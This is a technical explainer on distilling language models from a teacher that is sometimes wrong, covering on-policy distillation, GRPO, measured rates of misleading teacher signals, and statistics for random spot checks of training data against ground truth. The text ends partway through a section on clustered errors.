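# Safeguards for learning from a stronger model that is sometimes wrong

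## How a student learns from a stronger model, and what can go wrong

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or better at the task. With language models, the teacher may supply worked solutions for the student to copy, or probabilities used to grade what the student has written. Small models are cheaper to run and easier to update. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that a well-trained small model often outperforms a larger general one in its own field. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe supervising a student on text it wrote itself, or a similar method.

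The teacher fails some problems, and on others it reaches the right answer through faulty algebra. A training run can easily use hundreds of thousands of its solutions, far more than anyone can read. A student that imitates them learns the errors too, unless some part of the training procedure distinguishes errors from correct work. That requires ground truth, meaning correct answers or judgements that come from a source other than the teacher. Ground truth is expensive, so developers need to know how little of it they can manage with, and which errors they will miss as a result.

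### Three training signals

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The prefix is the text already there when the model picks the next token. A step is a larger unit that someone could judge right or wrong on its own, such as one line of reasoning or one action.

In supervised imitation the teacher writes a solution y to a problem x, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each of its tokens in turn. The quantity that training minimises is

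$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_S is the student's probability for token y_t, given the problem and the prefix. Suppose the teacher writes "7 × 8 = 54". A student that puts probability 0.95 on "56" and 0.02 on "54" incurs a loss of 3.9 at that token (the negative natural logarithm of 0.02), against 0.05 at a token it already expected with probability 0.95. Training pulls hardest where student and teacher disagree, and here the student was right.

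A developer who can read the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens can train the student to match that distribution instead of a single token. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this amounts to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) note in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that ordinary imitation of text minimises the same divergence, with the data in place of the teacher's distribution.

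Imitation has a known weakness even with a perfect teacher, because the student trains on prefixes the teacher wrote but then has to continue its own. An early mistake puts it in a situation the training data didn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. Song and Zheng cite the classic worst-case result that, with an error rate of ε per step, the total error over T steps can grow as εT², so doubling the length of a solution can quadruple the total error.

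On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the solution while the teacher scores each token of it. The score compares the two models' distributions at every prefix, and the comparison can run in either direction:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here v runs over all possible next tokens and π_T is the teacher's probability. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to any token that the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL penalises the student for producing tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL ignores the teacher's alternatives that the student never tries. Forward KL therefore tends to spread the student's probability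 over everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on one option that the teacher rates as likely.

Take two candidate tokens, A and B. The teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the student 0.5 each. Forward KL comes to 0.37 and reverse KL to 0.51. Most implementations skip the full sum and look only at the token the student happened to write. The formula, as the AllSpark Team (2026) give it in *Verify Before You Distill*, is

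$$A_t = \beta\left[\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

with β setting the scale. This log-ratio serves as the token's advantage, meaning how far the update should push that choice up or down relative to the student's usual behaviour. With β = 1, writing A earns +0.59 and writing B earns −1.61; the average over the student's choices is −0.51, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed.

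If B is the correct token instead, every number stays the same. The AllSpark Team stress that the formula measures distance from the teacher and contains no term for correctness.

Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as a plain arithmetic problem and answered wrongly. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it. A good score on a token means that the token is likely given the preceding text, which may itself be wrong.

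Student-written text is not a safeguard by itself either. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) independently varied who writes the text and the direction of KL when distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% throughout with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, where it depended heavily on the learning rate. Student-written text did help on harder variants of the arithmetic task.

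Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards drops the teacher altogether. The student attempts a problem several times, and a verifier, such as an answer match or a test suite, gives each finished attempt 1 or 0. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the version that the AllSpark Team use, attempt i out of G attempts gets

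$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a false step in the middle of a successful attempt is reinforced too. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The divisor is 0.5 for a problem that the student solves half the time and about 0.1 for one that it solves 1% of the time, so the division scales up the rare success five times as much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how the variant Dr. GRPO drops this division to remove the bias, and drops a second normalisation to remove a bias towards certain lengths.

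Outcome rewards depend on whether the answer is correct, but they provide little information per attempt, so learning from them is slow. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers, who took similar starting models to 67.6% on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Distillation used about a tenth of the computing time, which explains why developers accept a teacher that is sometimes wrong.

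### Average accuracy and local reliability

A teacher that scores 90% on a benchmark might solve each problem nine times out of ten, or it might always solve 90% of the problems and never solve the rest. In the first case, at least two of three independent attempts at a problem are correct 97% of the time, so asking again exposes most mistakes. In the second case, the teacher fails the same problems every time, and all the guidance a student gets on them is bad.

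Local reliability is the chance that the teacher is right on a given problem or at a given step. For whole problems the AllSpark Team define it as the teacher's expected verifier score,

$$R_T(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

or in words, the probability that a fresh teacher solution to problem x passes. A developer can estimate it by drawing a few solutions and counting.

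The teacher's reliability at a given step is harder to determine because it depends on the prefix, and in on-policy distillation the student writes the prefix, including any mistakes. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics a fixed teacher gets worse at finishing a student's solution as the student's part grows longer. Testing the teacher alone would not show this. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) also points out that a teacher with better overall results can still favour particular tokens for reasons unrelated to solving the task.

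### Four kinds of bad guidance

Scattered slips are mistakes that the teacher makes on one attempt and avoids on the next, such as dropping a minus sign or miscopying a figure. They follow no pattern, so similar correct examples should mostly outweigh them as long as they are rare.

Systematic errors recur on one kind of problem. A teacher that treats dependent events as independent will do so repeatedly, and the student's examples on that topic will all agree with one another. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers a workable way to separate such errors from slips. The method samples several solutions per problem and records how often they fail and how closely the wrong answers match. It labels frequent failure with the same wrong answer "stubborn", frequent failure with varying answers "inconsistent", and occasional failure "sporadic".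 The paper uses this method to profile students, but a developer who has the correct answers could also use it on a teacher.

Confident errors are wrong continuations to which the teacher gives high probability. They do more harm than hesitant errors because the advantage is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student writes a correct token to which it gave probability 0.6. If an unsure teacher gives that token 0.3, the advantage is −0.69. If the teacher is confident in a different token and gives the correct one 0.005, the advantage is −4.8, which pushes the student in the wrong direction about seven times as hard. Confident errors are also harder for a monitor to detect from the teacher's hesitation, because there is little of it. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes "committed" failures, in which a model locks onto a wrong path early, from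 failures in which uncertainty keeps building to the end. A systematic error can easily also be confident, and errors that are both are the worst case for most safeguards.

The remaining kind involves no mistake by the teacher at all. A step can be correct and still be useless to a particular student. Imagine that the teacher proposes a clever substitution in an integral. The student botches what follows seven times in eight, though it would have got there five times in eight by the pedestrian route. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, measure this with what they call student-executable value. They append the teacher's proposed token v to the current prefix c, let the student finish, and average the verifier's score R:

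$$V(v) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid c, v)}\left[R\right]$$

In the example, the substitution has a value of 0.125 and the ordinary method has a value of 0.625. These values depend on both the teacher and the student, and they change as the student improves.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, tested teacher proposals at uncertain positions in 61 problems and found 8 from which the student could not recover the right answer and 271 from which it could. Their teacher was a version of the student with extra information, so the two were unusually well matched. Different models can be far more mismatched. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained one small student under four teachers, and the highest-scoring teacher gave the worst results, leaving the student near 2% on a competition benchmark. Li, Zuo and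 colleagues, in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, conclude that distillation works only when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has something new to offer.

### Ten thousand solutions

If a teacher writes 10,000 solutions of 20 steps each and 1% of the steps are wrong, the solutions contain 2,000 wrong steps out of 200,000.

If errors occur independently, a solution has no wrong steps with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so about 18% of the solutions (some 1,800) contain at least one wrong step. If the same 2,000 wrong steps fall four to a solution, only 500 solutions, or 5%, are affected. The share can range from 1%, if 100 solutions have every step wrong, to 20%, if 2,000 solutions have one wrong step each.

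It is convenient to assume that errors at different steps are independent, but this is probably a poor assumption because each step builds on earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 solutions with wrong final answers and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. Of these solutions, 93.5% fitted one or more of six recognisable types of error, a pattern that random slips would not produce. The sample leaves out solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer, so it probably overstates how far a typical error spreads, but it is still evidence that errors cluster.

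Clustering can help or harm the student, depending on where the errors fall. Suppose the 500 faulty solutions are the set's only solutions on conditional probability. The teacher's steps are then 80% correct on that topic and every solution there contains an error, but its overall step accuracy is still 99%. A student trained on this set could become competent at everything else and reliably wrong about conditional probability. If the errors were independent, the student would instead see flawed solutions on every topic, nearly always alongside four times as many error-free ones.

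### The safeguards and the ground truth they need

Developers have seven main defences:

- Measuring the teacher's errors means scoring its work on a sample of the problems the student will train on, which takes correct answers for that sample, or expert judgements if the scoring goes step by step.
- Random spot checks compare randomly chosen items of guidance with ground truth, so only the chosen items need it.
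- Confidence signals flag guidance about which the teacher's own probabilities show doubt, and they need ground truth only on a test set, to establish whether doubt and error go together.
- Gates decide whether the teacher's signal counts on a given problem, solution or token, and the ones that test the teacher's answers directly need a verifier for every problem they cover.
- Learned deferral trains a rule for passing a decision to another model or a person, using past cases that show who was right.
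- Ensembles compare several teachers, which takes no ground truth until someone wants to know whether the teachers make the same mistakes.
- Mixing imitation with outcome rewards needs a verifier for every problem on which the reward is to count.

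## How often the teacher misleads, and when that harms the student

A teacher's own exam score poorly predicts how well it grades a student's text, so several groups have measured the grading directly. Their estimates of how often the teacher misleads range from about a fifth to about two thirds, but each group defined "misleading" differently.

### Scores that contradict the verifier

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked only the tokens of the final answer, because a verifier can determine whether the advantage there should be positive or negative. They call the teacher's signal noisy if a correct answer gets a negative advantage or an incorrect one gets a positive advantage. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they took one correct and one incorrect solution by the student, the open model Qwen3-1.7B, and had three larger Qwen3 models score both.

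The smallest teacher, with 4 billion parameters, gave a negative advantage to 20.4% of the correct answers and a positive advantage to 40.8% of the incorrect ones. Its overall error rate was 30.6%, compared with 34.7% for a teacher with 30 billion parameters and 50.6% for one with 235 billion.

The largest teacher gave a negative advantage to 97.8% of the correct answers and 96.6% of the incorrect ones. Half the sample was correct by construction, so a teacher that marks down every answer scores 50% on this measure regardless of its mathematical ability. The largest teacher's score of about 50% therefore doesn't show that it gets the mathematics wrong half the time.

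Any teacher that is very different from its student is likely to do this, because the average advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so it is never positive and falls as the two models move apart. A big model that would have worded the last line differently gives the student's tokens low probability whether or not the answer is right. Ding and Zhang also attribute the trend to this mismatch. The share of wrong signs therefore reflects both the teacher's distance from the student and its errors about the answer. It also doesn't show whether correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones.

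Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They drew 16 solutions per problem from a student, added up the teacher's scores over each whole solution, and counted the problems on which a wrong solution scored better than a correct one. Random scoring would give 50%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 35% to 39% on two sets of mathematics problems and 60% to 66% on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. For a 4-billion-parameter student from Google's Gemma family, it was 22% to 27% in mathematics and 38% on SuperGPQA. Increasing the teacher's size from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered the Qwen student's mathematics figures by less than two percentage points and raised the share on SuperGPQA.

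These totals also tend to favor shorter solutions, because a longer one has more tokens on which to lose points. If wrong answers to knowledge questions tend to be short, they will win some comparisons for that reason alone. A result as bad as 66% looks more like this sort of bias than ignorance, which should leave the teacher near 50%.

Wang and colleagues use the average advantage per token, which removes most of the length problem. Their measure, informativeness, is

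$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{A} \mid \text{correct}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{A} \mid \text{wrong}\right]$$

where Ā is a solution's average advantage per token. They computed it during the experiment in which the strongest of four teachers produced the worst student. For that teacher the difference stayed below zero, so on average the student's wrong solutions got better scores than its right ones. The teacher that eventually produced the best student also started below zero, and moved above it as training went on. An audit before the first training step would have rejected both.

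### The teacher on a wrong prefix

Most guidance concerns the text before the answer, where no verifier applies. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines this guidance by having the teacher continue the student's partial solutions. A Qwen3-1.7B student, partway through distillation, attempted 900 problems, and the researchers randomly picked 150 of its correct solutions and 150 of its incorrect ones. They cut each solution at seven points, spaced about an eighth of its length apart. The 4-billion-parameter teacher then finished the solution 16 times from each cut and solved the problem 16 times from scratch.

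On the correct solutions, the teacher succeeded at least 93% of the time from every cut. On incorrect solutions to 85 problems that the teacher could solve at least half the time on its own, its success rate fell from 82% with a blank page to 29% at the last cut. The survey by Song and Zheng linked this sort of decline to the length of the student's text, but the correct solutions controlled for length and showed no decline, so the mistakes in the text seem to be responsible. By the last cut, 35% of the teacher's completions ended in the student's wrong answer, compared with 1% from a blank page.

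A second run with a 0.6-billion-parameter student gave a similar but milder result. The teacher's accuracy fell from 89% to 38%, and 15% of its completions ended in the student's wrong answer.

In the incorrect solutions, 53% of the tokens followed a cut from which the teacher reached a correct answer less than one time in five. Incorrect solutions supplied 61% of all training tokens, so for about a third of the tokens the student trained on, even perfect imitation of the teacher would usually have led to a wrong answer.

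That doesn't make a third of the token scores wrong, because a line of algebra can follow properly from a false premise, and a teacher that rewards it is teaching correct algebra. A closer test is whether the teacher rewards a student for correcting an error. At 132 cuts, the researchers compared two continuations of 64 tokens, one that corrected the error and one that carried on with it. The correction scored higher by 0.24 per token, a weak signal in the right direction. When the researchers gave the teacher a written critique of the error, the gap grew to 1.47.

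The teacher can write such critiques itself. When it was asked to list the errors in a partial solution without seeing the reference answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, according to another model that had the answer. The proportion was about the same for partial solutions that the teacher could almost never complete correctly as for those it almost always could. So the teacher can often point out an error when asked, even if it would carry that error forward when continuing the text.

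I would not read too much into how steady that number is, because precision covers only the errors on the list, not the ones the teacher missed.

The judge also accepted entries that only restated an earlier mistake. Prefixes on which the teacher fails probably contain more mistakes, so a critic that picked lines at random would find more of them there. The critic's precision could therefore stay constant on these prefixes even if its skill declined.

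### Swapping a single token

A teacher's token can be correct and still not help the student, as with the clever substitution that the student then carries out incorrectly. To test for this, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, took 512 solutions by the student, Qwen3-1.7B, and replaced one token in each with the teacher's most probable token. They then let the student finish, always taking its own most probable token. The teacher was again a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They chose the position at random in one version of the test, and in the other they used the point where the two models' distributions differed most.

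| Position of the swap | Wrong answer became right | No change | Right answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.9% | 85.1% | 8.0% |
| Greatest disagreement | 9.6% | 80.6% | 9.8% |

Where the teacher and student disagreed most, using the teacher's token made about 49 failing solutions succeed and about 50 successful ones fail. The balance was similar (9.0% and 9.6%) when the teacher was the student itself, given extra information about the problem.

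These percentages are shares of all solutions, although only a wrong solution can improve and only a right one can get worse. The student scores 56.6% on held-out problems from the same collection. If it got about the same share of the 512 solutions right, the swap fixed about 22% of the wrong ones and broke about 17% of the right ones, which makes the teacher look slightly better than the original percentages do.

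The experiment also lacks a control in which the student keeps its own token and writes the rest again. At a random position the two models usually agree on the next token, so the swap often changes nothing. Yet 15% of the outcomes flipped, and much of that must come from rewriting the rest. Swaps at the points of greatest disagreement helped 2.7 percentage points more often than swaps at random positions and harmed 1.8 points more often. These differences are probably a better estimate of the effect of the teacher's token.

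Sabbaghi and colleagues connect the experiment to training with a theorem. For a small step of forward-KL imitation at a prefix h, the expected benefit to the student is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid h)}\left[A^S(h,a)\right]$$

where A^S(h,a) is the change in the student's chance of success if it writes token a and then carries on in its usual way. The average can be negative even when the teacher is much the better problem-solver. They go on to propose weighting the teacher's tokens by this quantity, which takes outcome rewards.

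In the same paper, plain forward-KL distillation raised this student from 56.6% to 73.2% on the held-out problems and from 14.7% to 32.1% on AIME 2024, although the swaps had an average effect near zero, which alone would suggest that plain imitation achieves nothing. The likely reason for the difference is that a swap changes one token but not how the student continues from it, while training changes both. A teacher's token may help only once the student has also learned how to continue from it. Single swaps are therefore good evidence that the teacher's choices can hurt the student in its current state, but weak evidence about the result of a full training run.

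### Random errors in theory

How much should a given error rate cost? Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, work this out for a teacher that behaves like a perfect one most of the time:

$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

Here s is the problem together with the prefix, π* is the perfect teacher, ν is a source of errors, and η is the error rate per step. The student has access only to the mixture of π* and ν, and the aim is for its output to match π*.

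Suppose first that the student can only copy finished solutions of H steps each. The number of solutions it needs grows like (1−η)^−H, and Sriraman and colleagues prove that on some tasks no method of learning from finished solutions can avoid this. The chance that a solution contains no error is (1−η)^H. With η = 0.1 and H = 100, only about one solution in 37,600 is error-free. In the worst case, every step after an error is uninformative, so almost none of the data shows what a perfect teacher would do at step 100.

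The data requirement grows only polynomially with H when the student writes the solution and asks the noisy teacher what it would do at each step. If the student has reached step 99 correctly, the teacher is still right about step 100 nine times in ten, and a few queries are enough to tell the right step from the errors. The table gives the values, at η = 0.1, of the factors in the theorems that depend on η and H.

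| Case | Student's access to the teacher | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Copies finished solutions | 418,000 | 16 billion |
| General | Queries on its own solutions | 12,300 | 49,400 |
| Perfect teacher always takes one fixed action | Copies finished solutions | 46,500 | 1.7 billion |
| Same, with errors spread over many actions | Queries on its own solutions | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The theorems leave out constant factors, and the general case requires more accuracy-related data than the fixed-action case, so the numbers are comparable only within each pair of rows. The product of η and H matters most. In the earlier example of 20-step solutions with 1% of steps wrong, copying would require only about 25% more data than with a perfect teacher.

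All of this assumes that the perfect teacher's choice keeps a weight of 1−η at every prefix, including those where the student has already made mistakes. If the developer doesn't know the error rate, the theorem for the last row requires α(1+ρ) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the error rate and ρ is the largest share of the errors that any single wrong action can take. This is equivalent to 1−α > αρ, so the right action must always outweigh any one wrong action.

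A teacher that treats dependent events as independent breaks this assumption, because it gives the correct step almost no weight on that topic, so η is close to 1 there. The theorems cover scattered errors but not a region where the teacher is always wrong. No amount of on-policy querying will reveal such a region.

In experiments by Sriraman and colleagues, ordinary on-policy distillation did badly even when the teacher's errors were scattered. They trained small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher that corrupted each token with probability 0.2 and, after its first error, corrupted every token. Copying the teacher failed, and so did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. A variant in which the student always writes its most probable token reached perfect accuracy. This makes sense because a student that matches a noisy teacher also learns the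 noise. If it samples its tokens, its solutions soon go wrong, but its most probable token is still the right one.

They repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma teacher whose sampling they made so random that it got 0% of the answers right. Only a version of the same variant learned anything. But this kind of randomness flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the token it originally ranked first was still ranked first. The result therefore doesn't show that a student can learn from a teacher that is confidently wrong, which ranks a wrong token first.

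### Students that improved anyway

In two experiments, however, bad guidance seemed to make no difference. In one, Ding and Zhang sorted the student's solutions by whether the teacher's signal on the final answer agreed with the verifier. They then trained one student on all the solutions, one only on those where the two disagreed, and one only on those where they agreed. All three reached similar accuracy on AIME 2024 after a similar number of steps.

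Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, instead sorted problems by whether the teachers had solved them. For each of two students, they chose a pair of teachers and built two training sets of 7,000 problems, one with problems both teachers had failed and one with problems both had solved. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

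| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The choice of teacher made a difference of up to 13 points. Whether the teacher had solved the problems mattered by less than two points, with slightly better results on the problems it had failed. In each pair of teachers, the more useful one had received extra reinforcement learning.

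Both results are real, but they show less than they seem to. Take the sorting in Ding and Zhang's experiment, which depends entirely on the tokens of the final answer. By the time a student writes its answer, the preceding text has usually settled what the answer will be, and the student is nearly certain of it. The push that training gives to a token the student has written is proportional to

$$A_t\,\bigl(1 - \pi_S(y_t)\bigr)$$

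If the student gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is −0.1 and the push is about −0.0001. If the student gives a token midway through the solution 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.15, the push is −0.49, over four thousand times as strong. An advantage with the wrong sign on the answer therefore hardly changes the student, which learns mostly from the thousands of other tokens. Nobody knows whether the teacher's signal on those tokens was any worse in the noisy group.

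There is also some doubt about whether the student was learning from the teacher at all. Ding and Zhang replaced the teacher's scores with a constant advantage of −0.5, applied to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability, and the student improved about as much. A constant of +0.2 ruined the student's performance. A refined version of this method, which uses no teacher and no correct answers, raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 from 13.4% to 48.9%, while distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher reached 32.1%.

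The teacher's errors may have mattered little because the student could already reason at length. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they do this before answering, and the experiments switched it off. With the mode on, the same student scores 46.6% without any training. Solutions grew much longer during both kinds of training, so much of the student's gain probably came from returning to longer reasoning, which a teacher can encourage even when it is wrong about the problem. Errors might well have mattered more if the student had needed a fact or method that only the teacher had, but Ding and Zhang didn't run the noise comparison on such a task.

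This explanation fits the experiment of Yang, Tang and colleagues less well, since their DeepSeek student already reasons at length and still gained 6.1 points. They propose that the student learns where to spread its probability over several tokens. To test this, they used a copy of the student as the teacher and rescaled its probabilities at each position to be as spread out as those of JustRL-1.5B, without changing how it ranked the tokens. An unmodified copy would have taught the student nothing, but after 100 training steps this one had produced a gain of 2.2 points, against 4.8 for JustRL-1.5B itself. Nearly half of the benefit was therefore available without any information about which token was better than another.

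Their label for failure is loose, however, because a teacher "failed" a problem if a single attempt came out wrong. A problem that both teachers solve half the time has a one-in-four chance of being in the failed set and the same chance of being in the solved set, so both sets contain some problems of this kind. Failed problems are also harder on average, and harder problems may be better training material, which would offset some of the damage from bad guidance. A teacher that can't finish a problem may also still score most of the student's steps sensibly. The result does show that a student can gain something from a problem its teacher gets wrong, but the experiment doesn't test a teacher that is consistently wrong about something the student would otherwise get right.

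Both papers stick to mathematics for these comparisons, with students below 2 billion parameters.

### Where bad guidance did cost something

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, found the opposite when they selected problems by the student's failures instead of the teacher's. They kept 904 training problems that Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, solved at most 75% of the time, so that many of the prefixes would contain mistakes. All eight of their training configurations lowered accuracy, even though the student's distribution moved closer to the teacher's. If the eight results were independent coin flips, the chance of all going the same way would be 0.0078.

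But the eight tests weren't independent. Most used the same 30 problems from AIME 2024, on which the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7%. One configuration, run with three random seeds, changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. Two of the eight weren't on-policy distillation, since one used a reward and no teacher and the other copied reference solutions. When the researchers tested two of the trained students on AIME 2025, both solved one more problem than before training.

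The same training code raised a weaker student from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, so a bug is unlikely. But the two experiments used different models, and their problems differed in difficulty and in how they were selected. Any of these could explain the different results. The study gives a developer reason to be wary of training only on a student's failures, but it doesn't establish how large the damage is.

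*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* gives a better estimate. Its method has the student rewrite a failed solution starting at its last error, using the teacher's critique. Ordinary distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.1% to 50.1% on six benchmarks, even though it trained on many tokens that followed hopeless prefixes. Adding the critiques raised the result to 54.7%. Some of that improvement comes from better text and from the reference answers, but one comparison isolates the effect of the teacher's scoring. With the reference answer removed from the feedback, the student reached 53.7% if the teacher saw the critique while scoring the rewrite, and 52.5% if it didn't. Misleading scores therefore lowered the result by about 1.2 points in this setting, where runs can differ by up to half a point by chance.

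A developer might accept that loss, but it is an average over every topic in the benchmarks. If conditional probability makes up 2% of the test, a student that falls from 60% to zero on it also loses 1.2 points overall. None of these experiments breaks down its results by topic.

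## Random spot checks against ground truth

A developer can estimate how often a teacher is wrong on a particular set of training data by checking a random sample of that data against ground truth. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities or a theory of why the teacher makes mistakes. A short calculation gives the uncertainty in the estimate.

### The procedure

The developer first decides whether one item is a step, a whole solution or a type of problem. The choice matters because faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a student to imitate a teacher's reasoning on medical exam questions and had a language model judge each step. On 784 questions, the student's final answer was correct both before and after training, so a check of final answers would have passed every solution.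 The judge called 22% of the steps in those solutions wrong before training and 37.5% after.

Many faulty steps have no effect on the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that in solutions by the reasoning models QwQ and R1, more than 80% of the faulty steps went unused in the rest of the solution. If only the answer matters, a developer can reasonably count such a solution as correct. But a student model that imitates the text also trains on the faulty steps, so for imitation it is better to spot-check individual steps than whole solutions.

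After any filtering, the developer uses a random number generator to draw items from the material the student will train on. Every item needs the same chance of selection, or at least a known one. The first 300 solutions in a file are not a random sample, and neither are the ones somebody happened to read.

Checkers should compare items with ground truth without seeing how sure the teacher was, because confident wording affects judgement. Jiang and colleagues ran one of their model judges with and without an instruction to ignore tone. The measured increase in the student's step error rate from training was 7.7 percentage points with the instruction and 14.3 points without it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, took the simpler precaution of deleting all confidence statements from the solutions before the judge saw them.

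The checker will be unable to decide some items, and the estimate should allow for them. If a checker finds 3 errors in 300 items and can't decide about 6 more, the error rate in the sample is between 1% and 3%. Leaving out the undecided items can exclude much of the sample. Two smaller judges that Jiang and colleagues tried gave no verdict on 52% to 76% of the steps.

In the last stage, the developer decides whether to train on the data. The developer should set the rule for this decision before looking at any results. For example, the rule could be to train only if the upper end of the estimated range is below 2%.

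### How many items to check

If a share p of the items is wrong, a random item is correct with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of items wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error |
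|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset, as long as the sample is a small part of it. About 300 checks estimate the error rate with nearly the same precision for 100,000 solutions as for 10 million.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample. The limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, which gives

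$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 random checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. In a set of 10,000 solutions, that still allows up to about 100 wrong ones.

If the sample does contain errors, an exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible rates. For k errors in n checks, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U satisfy

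$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

If k is the number of errors found, the 95% confidence interval runs from the error rate at which k or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Three errors in 300 checks give an estimate of 1% and an interval from 0.21% to 2.9%. A developer whose limit was 2% can't accept the data on that result, even though the estimate is half the limit, because the interval extends above 2%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks.

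### When errors cluster

The teacher in the earlier example wrote 10,000 solutions of 20 steps each, and 2,000 of the 200,000 steps were wrong. Someone who reads 15 whole solutions and finds all 300 steps correct can't use the rule of three to conclude that the step error rate is below 1%. The rule assumes that the steps were drawn independently, but they were drawn 20 at a time.

| How the 2,000 wrong steps fall | Flawed solutions | Chance that 15 solutions include a flawed one | Solutions needed for a 95% chance |
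|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 1,820 | 95% | 15 |
| Four to a solution | 500 | 54% | 59 |
| Twenty to a solution | 100 | 14% | 299 |

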